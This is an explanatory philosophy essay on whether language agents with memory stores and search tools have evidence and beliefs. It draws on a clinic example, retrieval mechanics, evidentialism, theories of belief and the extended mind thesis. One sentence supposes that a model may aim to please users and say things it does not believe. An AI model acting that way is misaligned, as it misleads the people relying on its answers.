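# Whether language model agents with external memory or search tools possess evidence and beliefs

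## What a language agent consists of and what it means to have evidence

A language agent is a software system made up of a language model, a store of notes or files, tools such as web search, and a program that connects them. The model produces text, and the program acts on it, for example by running a search or saving a note, then feeds the results back to the model. Developers and users often describe such agents as they would a person, saying that an agent found evidence, overlooked a document, or formed a belief about a customer. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, has several detailed accounts of what it takes to have evidence. Philosophers developed these accounts for people, whose memory is not divided into files, queries and inputs the way an agent's is.

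Take a clinic whose agent must choose a drug for a patient, Lin. She has an infection that penicillin would treat, and the agent will pick another antibiotic if an allergy seems likely. According to a nurse's note, Lin has taken penicillin without a reaction. The note could be in any of four places:

- On a website that the agent could search but has not searched.
- In the external store, among thousands of other notes, where nothing has called it up.
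- In the context window, the text that the model receives as input at one step, but without influence: the agent would have chosen the same drug had the note been absent.
- In the context window, with influence: the agent chooses penicillin because of the note.

It seems clear that the agent does not have the evidence when it is on a website the agent hasn't searched. The agent does seem to have the evidence when it is in a note that steers its choice, provided that a system of this kind can have evidence at all. Most disagreement is about the stored note and the idle one, and it depends largely on mechanical facts about where the text is and what it does there.

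### The parts of the system

The model is a neural network. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes such a network as layers of connected nodes, with a number called a weight on each connection. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well. Further training on sample conversations and human rankings of answers turns the network into an assistant that follows instructions. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while the agent works. General facts about penicillin are "in the weights", meaning the model can produce them without looking anything up. Lin's history is not in the weights unless her file was in the training text.

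Everything specific to the task, such as instructions, the conversation so far and search results, has to enter through the context window. In the network, a mechanism called attention updates each token's numerical representation with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. A note in the window therefore enters the computation, but its weight can be large or close to zero. Its position also matters, according to the survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025), which likens the window to human working memory. The likeness extends to forgetting, since the model keeps no trace of the note if the program leaves it out of the next input.

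The agent therefore also uses an external store, which consists of notes, files or a database outside the weights that the program reads when needed. The store remains useful even though context windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens in early GPT models to more than 200,000. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a long window keeps nothing from one session to the next and offers no way to delete a record or restrict access to it. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) points out that the model reprocesses every token in the window at every step, whereas a stored fact requires no processing until the program fetches it. That paper uses the CoALA scheme, in which retrieval means reading long-term memory and learning means writing to it. An agent can therefore "learn" that Lin tolerates penicillin without any change to its weights.

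The contents of the store can also change over time. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, include maintenance, consolidation and forgetting in the life cycle of an agent's memory. A clean-up routine might merge Lin's note into a summary, or delete it, before anyone asks about her.

A search tool works the same way for material outside the system. The model outputs a request in an agreed format, and the program runs the search and adds the results to the context window. In simpler designs, the program fetches documents for every question a user types, without a request from the model.

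### Retrieval, step by step

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) document a system of the simpler kind in unusual detail. They gave an OpenAI model access to 58 of Andy Clark's own publications and called the result Digital Andy. They split the texts into chunks in two ways, once into 7,931 paragraphs and once into 1,086 longer sections. A separate embedding model turned each chunk into a vector, a list of 1,536 numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings had vectors close together. They then stored the chunks and their vectors in a database.

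When a user asks something, the program turns the question into a vector $q$ in the same way and computes its squared distance from the vector $c$ of each chunk:

$$d(q,c)=\sum_{i=1}^{1536}(q_i-c_i)^2$$

A smaller distance means a closer match. The program then copies the $k$ closest chunks into the prompt, after an instruction to use them and before the user's question. Smart and colleagues set $k$ at 20 for paragraphs and 5 for sections.

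A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how this affects Lin's note. Let the question "Which antibiotic is safe for Lin?" have the vector (0.9, 0.2). A general leaflet on antibiotic safety lies at (0.9, 0.3), the penicillin note at (0.8, 0.4) and a billing record at (0.3, 0.7). Their squared distances from the question are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.61. With $k=1$, the leaflet goes into the window and the note stays in the store. With $k=2$, both go in. The two cases differ only in a setting in the connecting program. The score also measures how close a text is in meaning to the question, not how strongly it supports an answer, so a leaflet can outrank the one document about the patient.

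Chunk size can have the same effect. Digital Andy correctly answered a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when it used the paragraph store, where the top result mentioned her. When it used the section store, it failed to recognise that Clark had a cat, because none of the retrieved chunks mentioned Lolo. Smart and colleagues attribute this to the length of the chunks, since a long chunk's vector blurs the details in it. If Lin's note were one line in a ten-page discharge summary, the obvious question could fail to retrieve it even though it was in the store.

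After a retrieved item enters the window, the remaining step is uptake, the item's actual influence on the agent's reasoning, answer or action. When Smart and colleagues switched retrieval off and only told the model to impersonate Clark, it still explained "wideware", a term from his work, although under a default prompt it had said it did not know the word. The information was evidently already in the weights, so a correct answer with the right passage in the window does not prove that the passage influenced the answer. The researchers conclude that retrieved text did inform the answers, mainly because answers with retrieval differed from those without it and were better. This support is fairly weak, because they asked only 20 questions, took one response to each, and judged quality informally themselves. For Lin, the corresponding check would be to delete or reverse the note and see whether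 the choice of drug changes.

### Evidence, and having it

Evidence is the kind of thing that can make a difference to what it is reasonable to believe. Philosophers think many things can play this role, and usually not the physical objects a detective collects. The candidates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) include sense data, known propositions and current mental states. Gardiner (2021), in *Evidence*, adds facts, assertions and objects, and tentatively includes robots among the users of evidence.

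In Lin's case, at least three things could be the agent's evidence: the file itself, the proposition that a note in her record reports no reaction, and the proposition that she had no reaction. If the nurse mistakenly recorded no reaction, the second is true and the third is false, so the agent might have the second as evidence but not the third.

Reasonable belief depends on total evidence. Suppose a later entry shows that the nurse had mixed up two patients' files. The note then no longer supports a conclusion about Lin, and epistemologists would call the later entry an undercutting defeater. A laboratory report of a reaction would be a rebutting defeater, since it directly supports the opposite conclusion. A generous account of what evidence an agent has can therefore make some of its beliefs less reasonable, because if everything in the store counts, so does every forgotten entry that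 undermines the note.

Evidence possession is the relation an agent must have to a piece of evidence for that evidence to affect what the agent may rationally believe. It matters because of evidentialism, which Feldman and Conee (1985) define in *Evidentialism*. On their definition, a subject's belief, disbelief or suspended judgment about a proposition is justified at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence the subject has at that time. For example, we should suspend judgment on whether the number of ducks in existence is even, because our evidence favours neither answer.

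A note may be true and settle the question of Lin's allergy, yet make no difference to what the agent is justified in believing if the agent does not have it as evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* restricts evidence to a subject's own mental information. It adds that a cognitive ability, such as a knack for recognising complex shapes, is not itself evidence, even if it supplies evidence. By the same reasoning, a search tool is not evidence, even if it can find Lin's note in half a second. The restriction to mental information also means that a database entry can count as evidence only if the agent has mental states and the entry is, or produces, one of them.

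Feldman and Conee accept that failing to notice counterevidence leaves a person's justification unchanged. They discuss Hilary Kornblith's example of a young physicist who is too full of himself after a talk to hear a senior colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith considers the physicist's continued belief in his theory unjustified. Feldman and Conee reply that if he really is unaware of the objection, his evidence and justification are the same as before, and his fault is one of character. But if he notices *that* a colleague is objecting, he has some evidence against his theory, even if he misses the content. An agent that never searched the website is like the oblivious physicist. If its context window contains a line such as "allergy history: 1 unread file", however, it has evidence that a relevant record exists, though not the evidence in the record.

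The stored note is a harder case, and the formula does not settle whether the agent has it as evidence. In a footnote, Feldman and Conee say it is unclear whether a person has as evidence a proposition that she is not thinking of but could recall with some prompting. On the narrow view, an agent's evidence is only what it has in mind now. The moderate view also includes what it can readily bring to mind, and the wide view includes everything it has stored.

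Having evidence is also different from believing what it supports. An agent could have the note and draw no conclusion about penicillin, or it could reach the right conclusion for a bad reason. In another of Kornblith's examples, Alfred has excellent grounds for a proposition but believes it because he likes the sound of the sentence. Feldman and Conee say that believing the proposition is justified for Alfred, since it fits his evidence, but that his belief is not well founded. A well-founded belief must be justified and rest on evidence that the subject has and that supports it, provided that no fuller body of the subject's evidence counts against it.

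The idle note in the context window may be like Alfred's unused grounds or like the objection that the physicist never heard. In the first case, the agent has the evidence but fails to use it, so belief in Lin's tolerance is justified for the agent, though not well founded. In the second, the agent does not have the evidence at all. The way attention works does not settle which comparison is right. Attention runs over every token in the window, which suggests more contact with the note than a distracted man has with words he doesn't hear. But tokens can go through the computation without affecting the output, and it is not obvious that this amounts to having the information they report. If having evidence requires uptake, the note is like the unheard objection. But then an agent could never have evidence that it simply ignores, and people often do seem to ignore evidence they have.

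### Three disputes over "internal" and "external"

Engineers call the memory store "external" because it is outside the model's weights. Philosophers use the word "external" in at least three other ways, and much confusion about agents comes from switching between these meanings.

Internalists and externalists disagree about what fixes an agent's evidence. Fratantonio and McGlynn, in *Reassessing the Case Against Evidential Externalism*, explain the dispute using internal twins, two subjects who share all their non-factive mental states, meaning states such as belief or apparent memory that one can be in even when the content is false. Internalists hold that such twins must have the same evidence, and externalists deny it. Imagine two clinic agents with identical weights, stores and context windows. In one clinic, the note about Lin's tolerance is accurate. In the other, someone typed it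 into the wrong file, and Lin has had a severe reaction. An internalist who treats the two systems as twins will say that they have the same evidence. A supporter of E=K, Timothy Williamson's thesis that an agent's evidence is exactly what it knows, will say that at most the first has Lin's tolerance as evidence, because nobody can know a falsehood. An internalist can also require evidence to be true, since twins would still have the same evidence if evidence consisted of truths about how things seem to the subject.

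In a closely related debate about justification, Carter, Kallestrup and colleagues distinguish two forms of internalism in *Varieties of Externalism*. Accessibilists require that a subject be able to identify what justifies a belief by reflection alone, while mentalists require only that the justifiers be mental states. A person can hold either view without the other. For a language agent, accessibilism raises the question of whether querying its own database is a kind of reflection, while mentalism raises the question of whether a row in that database is a mental state.

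That last question is part of a dispute about where mental states are located. Internalists hold that they lie wholly within the individual, which for humans means inside the skin. The extended mind thesis is that objects outside the body can be parts of a mind when they play the right role. For a language agent, it is less clear what counts as outside, because the store is outside the model but inside the system of model, store, tools and program.

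The remaining dispute is over content, or what makes a thought about penicillin rather than something else. Content internalists say that a subject's inner state settles this, while content externalists say that its surroundings help to settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* presents the standard externalist argument, Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, which imagines a planet like ours except that a different substance fills its rivers and is called "water". A person on Earth and a molecule-for-molecule duplicate on Twin Earth would then have thoughts about different substances. Similarly, if clinics on Twin Earth used the name "penicillin" for a different molecule, an identical agent there with an identical note would have information about that molecule. Content externalism still allows thoughts to be in the head, just as a sunburn is on the skin even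 though it counts as sunburn only because the sun caused it.

Content externalism and the extended mind thesis are logically independent, and philosophers often accept one and reject the other. Either can be combined with different views about evidence. Someone might count the store as part of the agent's mind but be an internalist about evidence. On this view, two agents with the same weights, window and store have the same evidence, however the notes got there. Someone else might think the mind includes only the model, but that whether Lin's note gives the agent evidence depends on what happened when she took the drug.

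## Whether language agents have beliefs

If the clinic agent cannot believe anything, then on several accounts it cannot have evidence either. E=K limits evidence to what the agent knows, and philosophers usually assume that anyone who knows a fact also believes it. If evidence has to be mental, beliefs are the most likely candidates in a system without senses. And if the agent can't believe, disbelieve or suspend judgment about Lin's tolerance of penicillin, it has no attitude for her note to justify.

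Philosophers disagree about what having beliefs requires, so the question has to be answered separately for each theory. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) review the main theories and conclude that almost all of them allow language agents to have beliefs and desires. Their argument relies on one particular agent design.

### The memory stream

In 2023, Park and colleagues built language agents that live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written backstory that gives its job, relationships and goals. As the agent moves around the town, the program records everything it observes, as English sentences, in a file called the memory stream. Because the file gets long, the language model (a version of GPT-3.5) scores the memories for importance and picks out those relevant to the situation. The program then prompts the model to draw general conclusions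 from them, for example about the agent's values and relationships, and to write a plan for the day. The program adds these conclusions and plans to the memory stream, where they can affect what the agent does later.

One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program put this goal and a summary of important events into the planning step. The agent then met and invited every resident of the town, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into its plans.

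Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for such an agent's belief that P is a sentence in its memory stream with P as its content, and the best candidate for a desire that P is a sentence of the form "You desire that P". On this view, the clinic agent's belief that Lin tolerates penicillin would be a line in its memory store.

### Inner sentences, dispositions and roles

This proposal fits representationalism best. Representationalists hold that to believe that P is to have an inner state with P as its content and the right causal powers. In Jerry Fodor's version, these states must be able to be true or false, cause behaviour, and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as that people who want to hold a party and believe that guests need invitations tend to send them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentences in the memory stream meet all three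 conditions. Fodor also thought that thinking takes place in a "language of thought", and they say that this language is English for these agents.

The causal condition is harder to meet than this suggests. A sentence that the model never selects doesn't affect what the agent does. The nurse's note about Lin, for example, stayed in the store when the program retrieved only the closest match. A representationalist can reply that most human beliefs don't affect behaviour most of the time either, and that a belief needs only the power to do so in suitable circumstances. That seems right, but some stored notes would come up in almost any relevant situation, while others would come up only in response to an oddly worded question. The theory doesn't specify how easily a sentence must be able to affect behaviour to count as a belief.

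Dispositionalists explain belief in terms of how an agent is disposed to behave. Robert Stalnaker holds that you believe that P if you tend to act in ways that would get you what you want if P and your other beliefs were true. He defines desire in terms of belief in the same way, so we have to attribute the two together. The agent in Smallville acts as if it wants a party and believes that the residents don't yet know about it. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett also tie belief to behaviour. Dennett counts anything as a believer if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that the agent's long series of conversations would be hard to explain without mentioning the party.

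Neither view requires any particular internal structure, so the conditions for belief are easy to meet. On Stalnaker's account, even a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs. Dennett excludes thermometers by requiring that treating a system as a believer explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. Both views also attribute the belief to the whole agent because of how it behaves. The sentence in the file is only one cause of that behaviour, along with the search routine that finds it and the model that reads it.

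Eric Schwitzgebel includes conscious experiences among the dispositions that make up a belief. A nurse who believes that Lin tolerates penicillin will give it to her, will infer that a closely related drug is probably safe, and will feel surprised if a rash appears. An unconscious agent could have the first two dispositions but not the third, so on Schwitzgebel's view it would be a borderline case of a believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief has this link to experience. They argue that if aliens visited us, we could know that the aliens had beliefs while being unsure whether they were conscious. The example only partly supports them, since we might withdraw or weaken the attribution of belief if we found out that the aliens felt nothing.

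Functionalists identify a mental state by its role in a larger system, so their answer depends on which role they have in mind. Hilary Putnam identified mental states with states of the abstract computing machine that describes a creature's cognition, so an artificial system could have beliefs. David Lewis took the platitudes of everyday psychology, replaced words like "belief" with placeholders, and looked for whatever states fill them. On this account, language agents would have beliefs almost by design, because developers build memory streams to work roughly as these platitudes describe.

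Psychofunctionalists define belief by its role in scientific theories of human cognition, and they may well deny that language agents have beliefs. Nothing in human psychology closely resembles a text file whose lines a separate network scores and copies into its own input. Critics call psychofunctionalism chauvinistic because it could rule out belief in any creature that thinks by different means, however intelligent. It is the only kind of functionalism that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect to pose a problem for the claim that language agents have beliefs.

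### Judging by what people observe

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT has beliefs. They start from what people see it do, because they think it is a mistake to start from theories of belief, all of which face counterexamples. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, they say, it understands the question and answers correctly. On their view, anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them.

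Some philosophers treat answering questions as strong evidence of belief, without claiming that belief consists in it. They are therefore unmoved by thought experiments about mindless systems that behave just like us. Similarly, a man standing over a corpse with a knife might be innocent, but that bare possibility doesn't make us any less confident that he is the murderer.

Some sceptics deny that ChatGPT really answers questions. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them, and almost never mistake a tree for a speaker. They conclude that if many people talk to a language model and judge that it says and believes things, we should accept their judgment unless there is evidence against it.

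Our good record of recognizing minds is less convincing as evidence about language models than about dogs. We built that record when only people could converse fluently, so we may have been detecting people, and detecting minds only because people have them. Cappelen and Dever raise a version of this worry themselves. Developers train language models to continue human writing, so the models could seem like people to us whether or not they have minds.

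In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two kinds of argument that might overturn these everyday judgments. Both come from people who think it is always a mistake to attribute mental states to language models.

One kind of argument appeals to models' failures. If a model had some ability, it should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so a failure at one should make us less confident that the ability explains its successes. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this in principle, but point out that failures can have other causes. Models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word in pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry", which is more like a problem with eyesight than with reasoning. People make strange mistakes too. Many say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although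 Noah built it.

Language agents can also act inconsistently because a search fails. If the clinic agent chooses penicillin when a doctor asks about "Lin" but not when the doctor uses her patient number, its search may have missed the note the second time. That is some evidence that the agent lacks a stable belief, but much weaker evidence that it has no beliefs at all.

The other kind of argument appeals to how a model works or how developers trained it. A typical version is that a model only predicts the next token, so we needn't suppose that it believes anything. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the explanation without beliefs competes with the one that uses them, and is better. We can explain a nurse's choice of drug by what happens in her neurons, and this doesn't obviously conflict with explaining it by her beliefs. Next-token prediction is also an uninformative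 explanation, because it fits every possible output. It doesn't help us predict which drug the clinic agent will choose, but supposing that the agent believes Lin tolerates penicillin does. Grzankowski and colleagues think the argument has more force against claims of conscious experience, since a model that learned from human reports of experience would plausibly produce such reports even if it had no experiences.

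They conclude that neither kind of argument is decisive, and that everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute undemanding states such as beliefs to language models. They add that an account like Fodor's could be incomplete as a theory of human belief and still describe a simpler state that is genuinely mental, which they call "F-belief". A language agent might have F-beliefs, but this doesn't settle whether it has evidence, because philosophers developed their accounts of knowledge and justification for human belief. It would take a further argument to show that F-belief is enough for knowledge or justification.

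### Representations inside the model, and what the agent does

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for evidence of both internal representations and dispositions to act, because nearly every theory explains belief by some combination of the two. They study language models and the chatbots built on them, and the representations they look for are patterns of activity in the network. If they are right, an agent may have representations of the world that are not in its notes.

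They find strong evidence of representations. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the rules or the board. Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a separate small program that predicts from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. When the researchers left all the games that began with one of these moves out of the training data, the model still played those games as well as the others, so it had evidently learned more than a list of positions.

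A probe can find information that the model never uses, just as a note can be in the context window without affecting the choice of drug. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore also cite studies in which a model's output would have been different if these internal states had been different. They argue that models also meet conditions from other theories of representation, such as the requirement that the structure of the representations mirror what they represent.

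A system can represent something without believing it. To follow a story about a patient with an allergy, a model has to represent the allergy, but it shouldn't conclude that the patient exists. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore consider a stricter condition, under which a model has beliefs only if it systematically marks claims as true or false internally and uses those marks to decide what to output. Some researchers have argued that models do distinguish truth from falsehood internally, but Levinstein and Herrmann have argued that the studies behind this claim are flawed. Herrmann and Levinstein defend a representationalist account of belief for language models in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), but they regard the evidence that any model has beliefs as inconclusive.

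The evidence on dispositions to act is more mixed. A model that produces only text can still pursue goals in negotiation games, and coding agents now break a large task into parts, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to describe a coding agent as believing that a test has failed and wanting to fix the code. However, Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set the agent's goals, and that training may have produced competing tendencies with no unified set of desires behind them. They also object that current agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, so they don't build up lasting beliefs. This objection doesn't apply to an agent that keeps notes between sessions.

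They think the most serious problem is instability, because a small change in a prompt's wording can produce very different behaviour. One possible reply is that each session creates a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. They leave the matter open. The first reply would have an odd consequence for the clinic, where a note saved on Monday and read on Tuesday would be one agent's message to another rather than anyone's memory.

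### Shanahan's objection

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues that giving good answers doesn't show that a language model has beliefs. Suppose someone gives a bare language model the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is" and it continues with "Burundi". The model has predicted which words are likely to come next in human text, which is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Otherwise, a model that continues "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little" would know that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense. Shanahan accepts that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but an encyclopedia doesn't believe its entries.

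His main argument is that a system can have beliefs about the world we share only if it can update them appropriately in the light of evidence from that world. This ability is an essential part of telling truth from falsehood. Someone who doubts that Burundi is south of Rwanda can look at a map or ask a person who has been there. A bare model has nothing outside itself to check its words against. Neither more training text nor any clever mechanism the network developed during training would change this, because the model would still have no access to whatever makes its sentences true.

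Shanahan then considers a system much closer to a language agent. It regularly consults a trustworthy source, such as Wikipedia, and adjusts its model to keep its answers accurate, which looks like updating on evidence. He argues that the question is now about the larger system, since the model inside it still only predicts sequences and has no more access to the world than before. He thinks it at least makes sense to say that a whole system has beliefs, and that saying so is more compelling in a case like this.

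Shanahan still advises caution about saying that these systems have beliefs. A person who checks a fact on Wikipedia does much more than update a record of which words follow which. She learned language among other people in a shared world, and our expectations about believers come from dealing with creatures like her. Adding a camera or a robot body to a language model may not be enough to justify talk of belief. A system that labels a photograph "dog" might be responding to a kennel in the background, and a robot that carries out spoken instructions may still depend on a model that learned language from text alone. Shanahan leaves open the possibility that some artificial system could have beliefs, but he asks whether we would still want to use the word once we understood how the system works.

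Cappelen and Dever respond that many people are dogmatic and update their beliefs badly, yet still have beliefs. This does not address Shanahan's requirement, which is an ability to update beliefs rather than a good record of doing so. Even the most dogmatic people usually have this ability, since they can notice, for example, that it is raining.

They also argue that ChatGPT does update, and give an example. A user tells it that a bag contains 1,000 marbles, of which 999 are red and large and one is blue and small. The user picks one at random and asks how confident ChatGPT is that the marble is red. It answers 99.9%. The user then adds that the marble is small, and ChatGPT lowers its confidence to 0%. This is the right answer according to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities:

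$$P(\text{red}\mid\text{small})=\frac{P(\text{small}\mid\text{red})\,P(\text{red})}{P(\text{small})}=\frac{0\times 0.999}{0.001}=0$$

When the user asks what colour the marble is, ChatGPT says it is very likely blue. This answer is slightly too cautious, because blue is the only colour left.

The example shows that ChatGPT can revise a probability when it receives a new premise. It doesn't show that ChatGPT is responding to marbles, since it would presumably have given the same answers if the user had made up the bag. Cappelen and Dever also argue that being told something is a way of encountering a fact. Text connects a language model to the world indirectly, much as our sense organs connect us to it. A specialist in another city who has only read Lin's file is in a similar position, and we don't doubt that she has beliefs about Lin.

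A critic might say that the specialist could phone Lin or examine her, whereas a language model can only compare one piece of text with another. Cappelen and Dever reply that further testimony can settle doubts about earlier testimony, and that nobody can check their evidence against the world except by getting more evidence. But further testimony can settle those doubts only if it is at least partly independent of the earlier testimony. If three summaries in the store all copy the nurse's mistake, the second and third give the agent no better reason to trust the first. An agent that could order an allergy test and read the result would be in a much better position, because the result would depend on Lin's body and not on what someone had already written.

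The case against Shanahan is therefore stronger for an agent with tools than for ChatGPT in the marbles example. Such an agent can seek new evidence and rewrite its notes when the evidence contradicts them. It still hasn't learned what "rash" means by living among people who get rashes. That matters only if belief requires a shared way of life rather than just the right sort of responsiveness to facts, and the arguments on either side don't settle whether it does.

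Grace Helton also argues that having a belief requires being able to revise it. On her account, you have a belief only if you are obliged to change it when you meet strong counterevidence, and you can be obliged to do only what you are able to do. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, which might suggest that it has no beliefs, but Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models adapt to examples and corrections in the prompt. Helton's argument would then allow a model to have occurrent beliefs, in its current activity, but perhaps no standing beliefs in its weights. A language agent also has notes, which it can change and which last as standing beliefs do.

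### When the weights and the store disagree

Suppose the pharmacy on Mill Street used to open on Sundays. Many old web pages in the training text list those hours, so the model gives them unless something in the context window contradicts them. The pharmacy is now closed on Sundays, and the agent has saved a note about the change. One Sunday, Lin needs her antibiotic and asks the agent where to go. Let *p* be the proposition that the Mill Street pharmacy opens on Sundays. The weights favour *p*, but the saved note states not-*p*.

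If the agent follows the note whenever it is in the context window, what the agent believes depends on the theory of belief and on how often the program finds the note. Researchers have to measure whether agents in real systems follow notes this consistently.

| Account of belief | The program always retrieves the note when it is relevant | The program retrieves the note about half the time |
|---|---|---|
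| Representationalism | Not-*p*, and perhaps *p* as well | Perhaps both, with the note guiding some answers and the weights others |
| Representationalism with internal marking of truth | Whichever the model marks as true, probably not-*p* | Changes with what is in the context window |
| Dispositionalism and interpretationism | Not-*p* | No settled belief |
| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism, if the agent has no experiences | A borderline case of believing not-*p* | Even further from a clear case |
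| Lewis's functionalism | Not-*p* | Unclear, since the agent acts like a person who keeps forgetting |
| Psychofunctionalism | Possibly nothing | Possibly nothing |
| Helton's requirement that beliefs be revisable | Not-*p* if the note is a belief, but not *p* | The same |
| Shanahan's requirement of updating on a shared world | The model believes neither, and the whole agent perhaps believes not-*p* | The same, with a weaker case for the whole agent |

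Representationalists have two candidates for the agent's belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the language model to a cerebral cortex that processes beliefs kept in files, which suggests that the agent believes not-*p*. But if Goldstein and Levinstein are right that the network has representations of its own, it may also have a state that represents *p* and guides the agent's answers whenever the note is missing. A representationalist has no obvious reason to count the note and exclude that state, and if both count, the agent would have contradictory beliefs. This isn't absurd, since a person can know that a shop has closed and still set off for it out of habit.

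For dispositionalists, the reliability of the search matters much more. Lin might word her question in, say, 20 ways. If the program finds the note for 19 of them, the agent nearly always acts as though the pharmacy is closed, and one failure doesn't change what it believes. If the program finds the note for only 10, the agent sends Lin to Mill Street half the time. Neither a belief that *p* nor a belief that not-*p* explains that behaviour, even though the note is the same in both cases.

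Cappelen and Dever would judge by the agent's answers. In their rough model of how ChatGPT forms beliefs, it believes something because it is inclined to say it. If we extend this model to the clinic agent, the agent's inclination changes when the note enters the context window. Before the agent retrieves the note, it would not yet have the belief that the note could cause.

This difference affects what evidence the agent has. Suppose the note is true and came from a reliable source, but the program fails to retrieve it, so the agent sends Lin to Mill Street. If the note is already one of the agent's beliefs, the agent may well know that the pharmacy is closed. Under E=K, it then has that fact as evidence and gives Lin advice that goes against it. If the agent would come to believe that the pharmacy is closed only on retrieving the note, it lacks that evidence, and the fault lies in its search.

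## Whether an external store is part of the agent's memory

Whether a saved note can be one of the agent's beliefs before any search finds it depends partly on whether the store is part of the agent's memory. Engineers call such stores "memory", but they also use the word for laptop chips, so the name doesn't settle the question. The main argument for taking the word literally uses the example of a man with a notebook. Andy Clark, whose writings fill Digital Andy's database, and David Chalmers made this argument in *The Extended Mind* (1998) to defend the extended mind thesis for beliefs in particular.

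### Otto and Inga

Clark and Chalmers imagine two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed this even before she recalled it. It was a standing belief, one she held without thinking about it, as people hold most of their beliefs at any moment. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, in which he writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He finds the museum's address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. According to Clark and Chalmers, Otto also believed that the museum was there before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

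Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, rejects this conclusion but sets out the argument for it clearly. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. The entries in Otto's notebook play the same role in causing and explaining his behaviour and thoughts as standing beliefs in his brain.
2. Standing beliefs in Otto's brain are mental states of his.
3. Anything that plays the same causal and explanatory role as one of a person's mental states is itself a mental state of that person.
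4. So the entries are mental states of Otto's.
5. Anything that contains some of a person's mental states is part of that person's mind.
6. So the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. Clark and Chalmers support the first with the case of Twin Otto, who is just like Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and the difference between the notebooks explains why. They admit that Otto can't read his notebook in the dark and that someone could steal it, but they point out that Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep and that a surgeon could damage it. They also imagine Lucy, whose memory has an unusually slow connection to the rest of her brain. As long as Lucy can retrieve the address, she believes that the museum is on 53rd Street.

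The third premise is a form of functionalism. The computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps, gives it some support. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that rotating a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether a shape fits. If an implant in the brain did the same job, we would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the head.

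### Four kinds of store

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case of belief outside the body. They don't offer these as a strict definition, and they expect the word "belief" to fit less well as cases lack the features. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and automatically endorses what he reads. He also wrote the information down because he had consciously endorsed it. A language agent may not be conscious, but we can ask whether it accepted the information and saved it for that reason.

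| Store | Constant use | Easy availability | Automatic endorsement | Past endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A notes file the agent wrote | Yes, if the program searches it before every answer | Yes, for notes that ordinary questions bring up | Yes, if the agent acts on its notes without checking them | Yes for conclusions it chose to save, no for text the program logged automatically |
| A database its operator filled | The same | The same | Yes, if the agent follows instructions to rely on it | No |
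| A store shared by several agents | The same | The same | Yes, if each agent trusts the others' notes | Only for notes this agent chose to save |
| The open web | Only if the agent searches before most answers | Yes, for facts that one search brings up | No for a cautious agent, yes for a credulous one | No, except for anything the agent published itself |

Whether a store passes the first test can depend on whether the agent searches it for every question or only when the model calls for a search. The program behind Digital Andy searches its database every time, so it is more consistent than Otto, who might forget to look. In other agents, the model may answer from its weights without searching. Clark and Chalmers say that information in a personal organiser counts less clearly as belief if the owner often acts without consulting it. The same notes file could therefore be a good candidate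 for memory in an agent that always searches it, but more like a reference book in an agent that often doesn't.

The stores differ most on past endorsement, but Clark and Chalmers are unsure that this condition matters, because people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception without ever consciously endorsing them. If we drop the condition, the operator's database and the shared store meet the remaining ones about as well as the agent's own notes do. Clark and Chalmers accept that beliefs can depend on other people. They say that in a very interdependent couple, one partner could serve as the other's notebook.

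Clark and Chalmers think the Internet is likely to fail several of the conditions unless its user is unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark uses only the first three conditions. He counts Otto's notebook but excludes a book in his own home library. He also excludes Google on a phone, because people don't automatically endorse what they find there.

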